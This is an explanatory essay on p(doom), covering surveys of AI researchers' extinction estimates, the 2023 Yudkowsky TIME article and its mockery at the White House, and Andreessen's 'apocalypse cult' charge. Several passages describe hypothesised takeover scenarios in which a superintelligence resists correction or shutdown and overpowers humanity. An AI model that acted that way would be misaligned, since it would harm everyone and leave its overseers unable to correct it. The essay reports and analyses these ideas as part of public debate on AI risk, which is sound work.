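# Public near-certainty of AI doom and its use in ridiculing AI risk concern

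## What p(doom) means and what polled experts estimate

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. The notation comes from statistics, where P(x) is the probability of an event x. The worry is about systems more capable than today's, such as a superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than humans at nearly every mental task. Developers train an AI system towards some goal, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell has long warned that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". If the developers of a superintelligence got its goal wrong, they might be unable to correct the system or switch it off, and humanity could lose control of its future or die out.

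People disagree widely about how likely AI doom is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and Nate Soares, its president, say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will almost certainly die. In recent polls, the typical AI researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 5% or 10%. Opponents have mocked both positions as a doomsday religion, drawing much of their material from people who are nearly certain of doom. Whether this mockery has hurt people with lower estimates depends partly on what those estimates are and who holds them.

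### Origin of the term

The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to write "p(doom)", in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and the long-run dangers of AI. For more than a decade it remained half-joking shorthand among the forum's members and some AI researchers. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, and within months Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, were warning the public about such systems. That May, many of the best-known people in AI signed a one-sentence statement, which Field (2025) quotes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no probability, so people who put the risk anywhere from 1 to 90 per cent could sign it.

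By December 2023, the New York Times was explaining p(doom) to its business readers. Scribner (2026) explained it again for Axios in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, published in September 2026 after a public warning from inside the AI company Anthropic.

### What the number leaves open

Two people can state the same p(doom) and expect quite different futures, because they may define doom differently. In April 2023 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher (someone who tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), estimated a chance of about 50 per cent that humanity will have irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put human extinction at only about 20 per cent and an AI takeover also at about 20 per cent, with some overlap between the two. The Independent's headline reported a 50 per cent chance that AI ends in "doom", which a reader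 who takes doom to mean that everybody dies could mistake for his estimate of extinction.

Estimates also depend on the period they cover. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the risk of extinction above 10 per cent within the next decade, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). His estimate with no time limit must be at least that high and may be much higher. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two more estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 per cent in an interview and gave no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

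The largest differences come from whether the speaker assumes that anyone will build superintelligence at all. Leaving aside catastrophes from weaker systems,

P(doom) = P(someone builds superintelligence) × P(doom, given that someone builds it).

Two people may both think that superintelligence, if built, would kill everyone with a probability of 90 per cent, yet have different values of p(doom). If the first is sure that companies will build it, her p(doom) is 90 per cent. If the second sees a 60 per cent chance that governments will prevent it, his is 36 per cent. Their figures differ only because they disagree about politics. Bengio's figure of 20 per cent, from July 2023, similarly combined an even chance that AI would reach human level within a decade with a better than even chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. For a world that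 already has human-level AI, his figure would presumably have been above 50 per cent.

Hinton has given two numbers at once. His own impression is above 50 per cent, but after giving weight to the opinions of others he says 10 to 20. Numbers can also move fast: Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, went from about 20 per cent to more than 80 in roughly two years. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander dispute whether such figures mean anything, but people keep stating them, and they cover nearly the whole range from zero to one:

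| Person | Date | Stated figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2025 | 99.5% | Extinction from AI |
| Nate Soares | 2025 | above 95% | Extinction from AI |
| Geoffrey Irving | October 2026 | about 50% | Extinction, if someone creates superintelligence |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Yoshua Bengio | July 2023 | 20% | A catastrophic outcome |
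| Geoffrey Hinton | June 2024 | 10–20% | After allowing for others' views; above 50% on his own impression |
| Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta | April 2024 | below 0.01% | Less likely than an asteroid wiping us out |

### Three meanings of "doomer"

Newspapers have at some point called almost everyone in that table a doomer, except LeCun. The word is mostly pejorative, and people use it for three quite different beliefs.

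In the loosest sense, a doomer is anyone who finds extinction by AI plausible, with a probability of a few per cent or more. This includes Amodei, who runs an AI company, and more than half of the AI researchers polled in 2023. A stricter sense covers people who think extinction is probable, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who put the chance at 70 to 80 per cent in April 2025. The strictest sense covers only people who are near-certain, with a p(doom) of about 90 per cent or more. They include Yudkowsky, Soares and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose estimate is 99 per cent according to Field.

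Writers switch between meanings of "doomer" without saying so. A September 2026 Bloomberg article, published in translation by the Greek site Insider.gr, introduces doomers as people who predict a catastrophic outcome and names Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book as the extreme version of that view. It later reports the estimate of more than 10 per cent from inside Anthropic, along with calls by Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman for a slower pace, and concludes that the doomers are back. The article applies the word to a man who puts the risk at 99.5 per cent, a man who puts it at a little over 10 per cent, and two chief executives.

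Most prominent researchers who worry about AI doom put its probability between about 1 and 35 per cent, and some of them find near-certainty hard to defend. In August 2022, Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10 per cent or above 90 per cent if transformative AI arrived very soon.

### What AI researchers answer

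Most of what is known about the opinions of ordinary AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has polled authors at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the October 2023 survey. They wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in one of six leading venues the year before, around 20,000 people, and 2,778 took part, about 15 per cent.

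All participants were asked to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each was then asked one of three more direct questions, chosen at random.

| What the respondent had to estimate | Answers | Median | Share giving 10% or more |
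|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" outcome, assuming such machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances causing the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Newspapers correctly quote a median of 5 per cent and 38 to 51 per cent of researchers giving at least a 10 per cent chance, though the second figure is a range over four questions. Researchers asked about losing control of AI gave higher answers than those asked about AI advances in general, even though loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could ruin humanity and so cannot be likelier than all of them together. Mentioning loss of control probably made the danger easier to picture.

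People with a moderate p(doom) usually expect AI to turn out well. Sixty-eight per cent of these respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of those optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance.

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports the details in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies (10 per cent), and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the broadest extinction question, the median estimate rose from 5 per cent the year before to 10 per cent, and the mean rose from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. Across all three versions of the question, which received 1,489 answers, 51 per cent of researchers gave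 a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

The doubling of the median from 5 to 10 per cent between 2023 and 2024 overstates the change in opinion, in large part because people favour round numbers and few answer 7 or 8 per cent. About 47 per cent of respondents to the three direct questions gave 10 per cent or more in 2023, and 51 per cent did in 2024. That shift of four or five percentage points was enough to double the median, while the mean hardly moved.

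How many of these researchers are near-certain? The published averages set a ceiling. Call the share who answered 90 per cent or more s, and suppose that everybody else in the 2024 survey gave the lowest answer that the reported shares allow: 25 for the rest of the top 26 per cent, 10 for the next 25 per cent, and zero for the remainder. The mean would then be

90s + 25(0.26 − s) + 10(0.25) = 65s + 9.

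The actual mean was 18.2, so s cannot exceed 9.2/65, or about 14 per cent. The same calculation for the broadest 2023 question, where the mean was 16.2 and 47 per cent of answers were 10 or above, also gives a ceiling of about 14 per cent. The true share must be well below that, because reaching the ceiling would require that nobody answered 30, 50 or 70. So at least six in seven researchers are not near-certain, and half put the danger at 10 per cent or less.

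### Forecasters and people who work on AI safety

AI researchers know the technology but have no special record of accurate forecasting. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought specialists in AI, nuclear war and biological risk together with 88 superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions. Participants worked in teams, argued with one another and competed for money.

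The median expert put the risk of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent, according to the institute's summary, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The gap was proportionally wider for extinction caused by AI. Grace and colleagues list medians of 0.38 per cent for superforecasters, 3 per cent for AI experts and 4.75 per cent for a group of 15 people who study existential risk in general. Estimates near certainty were rare. Among experts and superforecasters who gave any risk above zero, only about one in twenty put the risk of AI extinction by 2100 above 37 per cent.

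The organisers had hoped that argument would bring the groups together, but it did not, as Alexander recounted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. In a later project by the same institute, sceptical and worried forecasters looked for near-term questions whose answers might settle the matter. One of the best they found was expected to close about 1 percentage point of a gap of roughly 20. The sceptics and the worried were fairly close, at 30 and 40 per cent, on a much broader bad outcome over the next thousand years, which included population collapse or very low well-being as well as extinction. Part of their disagreement is evidently about how soon a catastrophe would happen and what counts as one. The tournament ended before the launch of ChatGPT, so its AI estimates are old.

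People who work on reducing these risks give higher figures. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published. The median was 25 per cent and the mean 34, and the middle half of the answers lay between 14 and 50. Nine people, or 15 per cent, said 70 or more, and the highest answer was 95, so between one and nine of the 59 were near-certain, depending on the threshold. One attendee put extinction below 10 per cent and worried mostly about disempowerment. A critic who knew the event pointed out that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a set of ideas. The criticism is fair, and allies of Yudkowsky were probably under-represented. *Existential risk from AI survey results* reports an older poll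 with the same tilt. A commenter on it observed that its estimates were notably higher than those of three earlier anonymous surveys.

The AI Impacts samples probably contain too few people from the leading companies, because Grace's team collects addresses from conferences where those companies have been publishing less. In autumn 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research released interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which the Czech site Smartmania describes in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje*. Irving compared the odds of extinction to a coin toss. The Jerusalem Post reported that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put them at 10 per cent or more, which he called "ridiculously high". Palisade says the twelve are not representative, because it recruited through its own contacts and safety staff were the most likely to agree.

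Estimates can depend heavily on who is polled. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a poll of the audience taken before a Harvard event on AI risk, using a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. The mean answer was 50.5 per cent, three times the mean among the researchers in that survey. The wording differed slightly and the polls were two years apart, but most of the gap probably comes from who chooses to attend such an event.

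### Objections to the surveys

When the 2023 results came out, headlines said that researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* was one of several articles that disputed this. Grace has since answered common complaints in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, some more convincingly than others.

Critics are wrong to say that hardly anyone answered the extinction question in the 2023 survey. Only about a quarter of participants saw the version with the 100-year deadline, but the others saw a related version, and around 95 per cent of the people who began the survey finished it. The criticism is more justified for the 2022 survey, in which 149 people answered the broadest version and 162 answered the one about control.

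A response rate of 15 per cent is low in absolute terms. Grace replies that surveys with more than 20,000 invitations can expect about 10 per cent, and that a comparable recent poll of AI researchers got 4 per cent. These comparisons defend the team's diligence but don't show whether the 85 per cent who didn't respond think differently. The FAQ has better arguments on that point. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", not risk, and the team paid participants so that bored or busy people would answer too. Only about 10 per cent of respondents said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs, which limits how many activists could have taken part. The strongest argument is that respondents who had thought about the subject little or very little also gave a median of 5 per cent.

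This last result refutes the charge that activists produced the number. But if people who barely remember thinking about the question give the same answer as everyone else, 5 per cent may be what an educated person writes down for "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". Field found in his own survey that many AI experts, though skilled at machine learning, have had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety, and that this explains part of their disagreement. He describes two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent they may not be able to control. People in the AI Impacts sample who had thought more about the question gave somewhat higher figures, so familiarity with it does not seem to remove the worry, though worried people may also think about it more.

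The most serious problem is that estimates depend on how the question is worded. In a study connected with the forecasting tournament, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower when the researchers first showed them examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". Grace does not think that people who write 5 per cent mean something tiny. Someone who believed the chance was one in a million and felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, and the many answers of 10 per cent and above would be even harder to explain. She is probably right about the rounding, but the experiment suggests that many people have no settled number to report, and she also calls experts' predictions inconsistent and unreliable. For example, the AI researchers expected machines to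 do every task better than people by 2047 but every occupation only by 2116, although occupations are made up of tasks.

Grace also concedes that the direct questions ask about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which headline writers missed. She suspects that literal extinction was only a small part of what respondents had in mind. Some critics also note that the survey was funded by Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both of which fund work on AI risk. She answers that such funding is easy to find and that much of it goes to participants, to avoid a biased sample.

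When another poll asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern with AI, only 3 per cent named existential risk. Portfolio points out that this is compatible with the earlier result. A researcher's main concern may be disinformation, and they may still put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten.

### Why a few per cent could be enough

Few people would board an aircraft with a one-in-twenty chance of crashing, but readers who first see a p(doom) of 5 per cent often find it reassuring because the outcome probably won't happen. For scale, 5 per cent of the world's population is about 400 million people.

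Whether a given p(doom) is acceptable also depends on the benefits of AI. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask what probability of extinction, p, a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for much faster growth. As a simplified example, let the welfare of everyone now alive be 1 if AI stops where it is, 1 + g if advanced AI goes well, and 0 if it kills them. Going ahead is then better in expectation only if (1 − p)(1 + g) > 1, that is, if p is below g/(1 + g). If AI would make lives a quarter better, the limit is 20 per cent. If it would make them 5 per cent better, the limit is just under 5 per cent, about the median researcher's estimate in 2023. Anyone who also counts future generations will set the limit lower, because faster growth mostly brings forward gains that would have come anyway, while extinction permanently prevents them.

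Safety research and outside testing are better options than going ahead blindly or stopping. Even if they reduced total welfare by 1 per cent, an enormous loss, they would be worth it at a p(doom) of 5 per cent if they lowered the risk to 4 per cent. At LeCun's figure of under 0.01 per cent, this argument would justify almost no loss of welfare, so it depends on p(doom), but a rough estimate is enough. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the risk of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent, of which Growiec and Prettner attribute about 3 percentage points to AI. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk from AI at about 10 per cent. Either estimate of the AI risk would justify a great deal of precaution.

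Critics of the argument say that the estimates are too uncertain to base policy on, and that delay would also lead to deaths, such as those of patients whom an earlier AI-discovered cure would have saved. Both points are stronger objections to a halt than to research and testing, and the AI researchers polled in December 2024 seem to have agreed. Seventy-two per cent wanted more work on AI safety. Asked what pace of progress would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose slower, 34 per cent chose faster, and only 9 per cent chose much slower. Opinion may have changed since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

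## "Literally everyone on Earth will die": the 2023 magazine article

In the spring of 2023, Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom, rather than the typical researcher's much lower estimate, reached the White House briefing room. He had been telling a smaller audience for some time that everyone would die.

### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky posted an essay on LessWrong under the title "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", MIRI being his Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argued that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, and that nobody had a plan with a real chance of working. People who agreed with him should stop pretending otherwise and judge their work by how much it improved the log odds of survival:

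log odds = log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that humanity survives.

On this scale, raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent counts as much as raising it from 50 to 67 per cent, because both changes roughly double the odds. Yudkowsky called such gains "dignity", and they give even someone who expects to lose a reason to work.

The date confused people, as did a passage near the end in which Yudkowsky half pretended that the essay was an April Fool's joke. A colleague then explained, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares approved, that only this passage and the title were jokes and that the pessimism was sincere. The colleague also denied that everyone at the institute shared it. He had polled MIRI's researchers a year earlier, and only two of the five who replied were near-certain that AI would go badly wrong. The five estimates were 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 per cent.

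Some of the sharpest objections came from people already worried about AI. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* assumed for the sake of argument that humanity was very likely doomed, and still called the framing demotivating and depressing. One commenter warned that the essay would make it harder to deal with outsiders. Another expected early human-level AI to arrive without killing anyone, making Yudkowsky and others in his circle a laughing stock.

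### The podcast and the article

The cryptocurrency podcast Bankless had never done an episode on AI before it invited Yudkowsky. The hosts released the conversation on 20 February 2023 as *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. According to the *Full Transcript*, they opened with a clip of him saying that he could hear "the last winds start to blow". He also said in the clip that the AI of the day could not end the world by itself, and that he feared what all the money going into the field would eventually produce.

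The Bankless hosts took Yudkowsky seriously. On the page selling digital collectibles of their episode *We're All Gonna Die* (2023), they wrote that the conversation had sent them into an existential crisis, and they summed up his view as "Humanity is doomed." They later recorded a rebuttal, *We're Not Going to Die*, with the economist Robin Hanson, who had long disagreed with Yudkowsky on the subject.

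In late March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little and didn't sign it. On 29 March TIME published his reasons. He wrote that if anyone builds an AI much smarter than humans "under anything remotely like the current circumstances", the most likely result is that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

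The claim applies only if somebody builds such a system with roughly today's understanding of how to control one. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity could in principle survive creating something much smarter than itself, given enough preparation and new science. He gave no date or percentage. "Most likely" could mean 60 per cent, but in the next sentence he called the outcome "the obvious thing that would happen", and towards the end he wrote flatly that if we go ahead everyone will die.

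Yudkowsky put the probability of doom, given that someone builds superintelligence, close to one. He did not estimate the probability that someone would build it, since he was asking governments to lower it. Two days later he wrote on Twitter that he did not expect any government to adopt his proposal and that he expected everyone to die, implying that he thought this second probability was high too.

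Yudkowsky argued that nobody knows how to make an AI care about people, and that an AI that doesn't care about them will use their atoms for something else. He expected humans to lose a conflict with it as surely as a ten-year-old loses at chess to Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. The AI would not have to stay inside computers, he wrote, because laboratories already make proteins to order from emailed DNA sequences. Humanity could not learn from its first failure because everyone would be dead. He guessed that making such systems safe might take thirty years or more.

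The weakest step in the argument is from imperfect control of AI to everyone's death. A commenter on LessWrong had asked the year before why partly successful alignment should always end in doom, and Yudkowsky did little to answer that in TIME. He had about two pages and spent much of the space arguing that governments should stop all large training runs everywhere and indefinitely, cap the computing power anyone may use, track the chips, and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

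Yudkowsky quoted an email from his partner about her daughter Nina, who had lost a tooth on the day GPT-4's test scores came out, and wrote about the grief of thinking that the girl would not get the chance to grow up. Near the end, he wrote "Shut it all down" as a separate paragraph.

### Laughter at the White House

The next day, 30 March, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked about AI at the White House press briefing. According to the official transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), he began with the open letter, saying that a thousand of the world's smartest people wanted the government to regulate AI, and asked whether it would. Jean-Pierre answered seriously, saying that the administration had released a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights the previous October and that a comprehensive process was under way.

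Doocy then said that an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom he did not name, had warned that without an indefinite pause in AI development "literally everyone on Earth will die". He asked Jean-Pierre, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" The room laughed, and so did Jean-Pierre, who told him that his delivery was quite something.

"It sounds crazy. But is it?" Doocy asked. Jean-Pierre repeated that there was a process. He asked if President Biden was worried that AI could become self-aware. She said that the administration was taking the matter very seriously and that Doocy had described the risks in a very dramatic way. He asked if there was anything more dramatic than everyone on Earth dying. There was more laughter, and Jean-Pierre thanked him "for the drama" and took another question. The next reporter apologised for raising "a little more serious topic",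 Russia's recent arrest of the American journalist Evan Gershkovich. The stenographer marked laughter in the room four times and Jean-Pierre's own laugh once.

Yudkowsky had written that everyone would die if someone built a superhuman AI with today's methods, but in Doocy's version everyone would die if nobody declared an indefinite pause. For Yudkowsky the two claims are nearly equivalent, since he expects companies to build such an AI if nobody stops them. A listener who knew only ChatGPT, however, could easily take Doocy to mean that existing chatbots were about to kill everyone. The question about self-awareness came from films, and Yudkowsky had written that the danger did not depend on whether AI was conscious.

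Some of the laughter was for Doocy's performance, and Jean-Pierre's response to the quotation was in substance the one she had given to the letter a minute earlier. But the quotation did change the mood, and several outlets reported on that mood. The Independent's headline, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means* everyone will die (Asher, 2023), was about her laughter. The headline of Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* described a grilling about a "robot apocalypse". Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* included Yudkowsky's full sentence, with its condition, next to the joke.

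People who shared the worry were divided about the episode. Commenting on a copy of the article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader compared the clip to *Don't Look Up*, the 2021 film in which television hosts and politicians laugh off two astronomers who have found a comet heading for Earth. Another thought the military part of the proposal was the kind of crazy-sounding idea the community should reject. Still, the article had brought the subject into the briefing room, and some columnists took it seriously. BusinessWorld's *The aliens have landed, and we created them* (2023) said that few predictions of doom were as arresting as this one and that its author was "not some random Cassandra".

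### Critics who saw only panic

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has written a book about the press's turn against technology companies, thought the article had brought the world to "the height of hysteria". In Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* she grouped Yudkowsky with Sam Altman, the campaigner Tristan Harris and the organisers of the open letter. None of the others had claimed near-certainty. She quoted Altman as saying that AI is "potentially very good, potentially very terrible". She explained Altman's warnings as marketing and Yudkowsky's as a way of making a living.

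She also proposed seven signs of an AI doomer, including making up scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity, having no evidence for them, and having seen too much science fiction. None of the seven involves a probability. The psychologist Gary Marcus had asked whether he counted as a doomer, since he doubted that robots would take over but feared that AI misinformation would undermine democracy, and she told him no. Her test therefore separates people who talk about extinction from people who talk about other harms, and someone who puts extinction at 10 per cent can count as a doomer as easily as Yudkowsky. Readers applied the test this way in the comments, adding Stuart Russell and the philosopher Nick Bostrom to the list, though one reader objected that going over the top on some points was no reason to discount everything these people said.

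Weiss-Blatt quoted two other critics with approval. Yann LeCun compared "AI doomism" to an apocalyptic religion with prophecies of fire and brimstone, a comparison that the investor Marc Andreessen took further in June. Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, told Yudkowsky that people were far more likely to die from lightning, peanut allergies or burning nightwear than from AI. If the chance of death by lightning is 1 in 300,000, Shermer's claim implies that the median researcher's estimate of 5 per cent is more than 15,000 times too high. His argument, if it worked, would refute nearly everyone in the surveys as well as Yudkowsky. I don't think it works, because past deaths are a poor guide to something that has never happened before. Nuclear weapons, for example, had killed no one by 1940.

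In *AI doomers will doom us*, the blogger Vivek Haldar also generalized from one man to a movement, writing that the "AI doomers are everywhere" and that they wanted to start blowing things up. He traced this to longtermism, the view that the interests of the enormous number of people who might live in the future should weigh heavily in what we do now. He argued that this view could make almost any suffering today seem worth it. That is a real worry about longtermism, but it doesn't fit the TIME article, in which Yudkowsky wrote about people alive now, and about one child in particular.

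Haldar's better argument was about enforcement. To be sure that nobody is training a forbidden system, governments would have to monitor data centres, chip factories and perhaps electricity use, and he feared that the body doing this would go on to police other technologies. He preferred the example of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safety rules for their own experiments with recombinant DNA. But those biologists had begun with a voluntary moratorium, which is close to what the open letter asked of the AI companies. The surveillance Haldar feared follows from a permanent worldwide ban, whereas somebody with a p(doom) of 10 per cent may want only safety research and outside testing.

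### The one-sentence statement

The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction risk on 30 May 2023, two months after the TIME article. The statement gave no probability or timetable and proposed no policy. Its more than 350 initial signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Bill Gates and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign.

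Politicians treated the statement with respect. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said that his government was "looking very carefully at this", and about a week later he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. When reporters asked Jean-Pierre about the statement, she called AI one of the most powerful technologies of our time and said that its risks had to be dealt with first. The signatories probably mattered more than the milder wording, since the same sentence would probably have got little attention if Yudkowsky alone had signed it. This time they included the chief executives of the AI companies and two of the most cited scientists in the field, and Hinton had left Google that month to speak freely.

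The signatories drew mockery despite their milder wording. LeCun wrote that the most common reaction of AI researchers to "these prophecies of doom" was "face palming". He had also used the word "prophecies" in the exchange about Yudkowsky, and now applied it to people like Hinton and Bengio. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan was more measured, telling the BBC that current AI was nowhere near capable enough for such risks and that talk of them drew attention away from harms that were already happening.

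On 27 June *Nature* made the second of these points in an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Its examples of doomsday talk were the open letter, Hinton's resignation and the one-sentence statement. Yudkowsky was not among them. The editors objected that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, helps technology companies attract investment, and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists decide which risks matter. They did not object to excessive certainty, and their complaint would apply equally to somebody who often said that extinction had a 3 per cent chance.

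A year later, *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) described a similar mix of complaints from researchers who study AI's present harms about people who worry about losing control of it. One is that the worried people make absolute claims without admitting uncertainty, which is a fair charge against the TIME article. Another is that they assign probabilities to catastrophes without evidence, which applies to anyone who states a p(doom). Most of the rest concern who the worried people are, who funds them and whose problems they neglect. Near-certainty gave the critics their most quotable complaint, but they would have had many others without it.

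### People whom Yudkowsky put off

None of this settles whether Yudkowsky turned ordinary listeners away from the subject, but there are some first-hand accounts. Under the "Death with Dignity" essay, a LessWrong commenter described a brother he greatly respected who had decided not to worry about advanced AI specifically because of Yudkowsky. The brother saw Yudkowsky as a well-known alarmist who gave off "culty" and "obviously wrong" vibes, and concluded that the community's arguments weren't worth his time. The commenter couldn't blame his brother, because he wouldn't examine the arguments of an apparent doomsday cult either.

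The brother clearly rejected a whole subject because of one advocate, but the commenter's main examples of what had put him off were two old stories. One was Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who did not help to create it. Yudkowsky made it famous by banning discussion of it on LessWrong. The other was Yudkowsky's refusal to publish the transcripts of a game in which he played an AI and tried to talk a human into letting it out of a box. He might have put the brother off just as much if his p(doom) had been 20 per cent. The comment also dates from April 2022, before the podcast and the article, so it isn't evidence of their effect.

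Other commenters on the same essay reported the opposite. At least two wrote that it had persuaded them to work on alignment themselves, because they could no longer leave the problem to the experts. Another argued that without Yudkowsky far fewer people would have believed there was a problem. These accounts are no better as evidence, because they come from people who were already reading LessWrong and leave out those who glanced at the forum once and left. Nor can anyone know whether the brother would have stayed away for some other reason. The same commenter knew of a second person, with "enormous cultural influence", who lost interest after a researcher at Google linked the movement to the far right, which had nothing to do with anyone's p(doom).

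## Andreessen's charge that AI risk is an apocalypse cult

LeCun had compared the fear of AI doom to an apocalyptic religion only in passing, but in June 2023 Marc Andreessen built an argument on the comparison. Andreessen co-wrote Mosaic, the browser that brought the web to a mass audience, and co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. He published his 7,000-word essay, *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), a week after the one-sentence statement on extinction. He told a podcast that he had written it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington, as Shin (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*.

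### Baptists, bootleggers and cultists

Andreessen divided the people calling for AI regulation into Baptists and bootleggers, terms economists take from Prohibition. Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they sincerely believed alcohol was ruining society, and bootleggers supported it because they profited from it. In AI, he wrote, the Baptists are true believers in an existential threat, and the bootleggers are chief executives who hope regulation will protect them from start-ups and open-source rivals. He thought the bootleggers usually win. After the 2008 financial crisis, for example, Congress set out to end "too big to fail", but the biggest banks grew bigger. He also suspected some apparent Baptists of being bootleggers, because universities, think tanks or activist groups paid them to attack AI.

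Andreessen admitted that it wasn't enough to question people's motives. He wrote that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and that it isn't alive, so it doesn't want anything and will no more come to life than a toaster will. But the people he was answering don't think AI has to be alive to be dangerous. A chess program isn't alive, yet it beats people who are doing their best to stop it. Andreessen also complained that the believers had no testable hypothesis, an objection that critics later made against Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book.

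He then returned to motives. California has had thousands of cults, he wrote, some of which ended in violence and death, and AI risk "has developed into a cult" as well. It had attracted fringe characters, some real industry experts and a good many wealthy donors. He argued that its members sounded extreme because they had whipped themselves into a frenzy. He was surprised that more people didn't recognise the pattern of a millenarian movement, which expects an imminent and total transformation of the world, usually one in which a particular group is saved.

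Andreessen mentioned a "full panoply of cult behaviors" but didn't describe any of them. He said that the cult was obvious to everyone in the San Francisco Bay Area, and otherwise relied on links to Yudkowsky's TIME article and Bankless interview, news about Sam Bankman-Fried (a cryptocurrency billionaire who had funded AI safety work before his exchange collapsed), and a former MIRI researcher's memoir of her troubled time around the institute. The memoir is the best evidence of the four, because it is about how people in the group treated one another. But she posted it on LessWrong, where members of the group argued about it at length, and cults don't usually host accusations against themselves.

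Andreessen counted "actual innovators of the technology" among the true believers, a phrase that fits Hinton, whose resignation from Google he linked to. In the next sentence he attributed "bizarre and extreme" demands to the same people, from a ban on AI development to airstrikes on data centres and nuclear war. Hinton hadn't asked for any of these. The demand for airstrikes came from Yudkowsky, and the one for nuclear war from a hostile reading of his article. Andreessen didn't mention a probability in the passage, so it doesn't distinguish a p(doom) of 99 per cent from one of 10 per cent.

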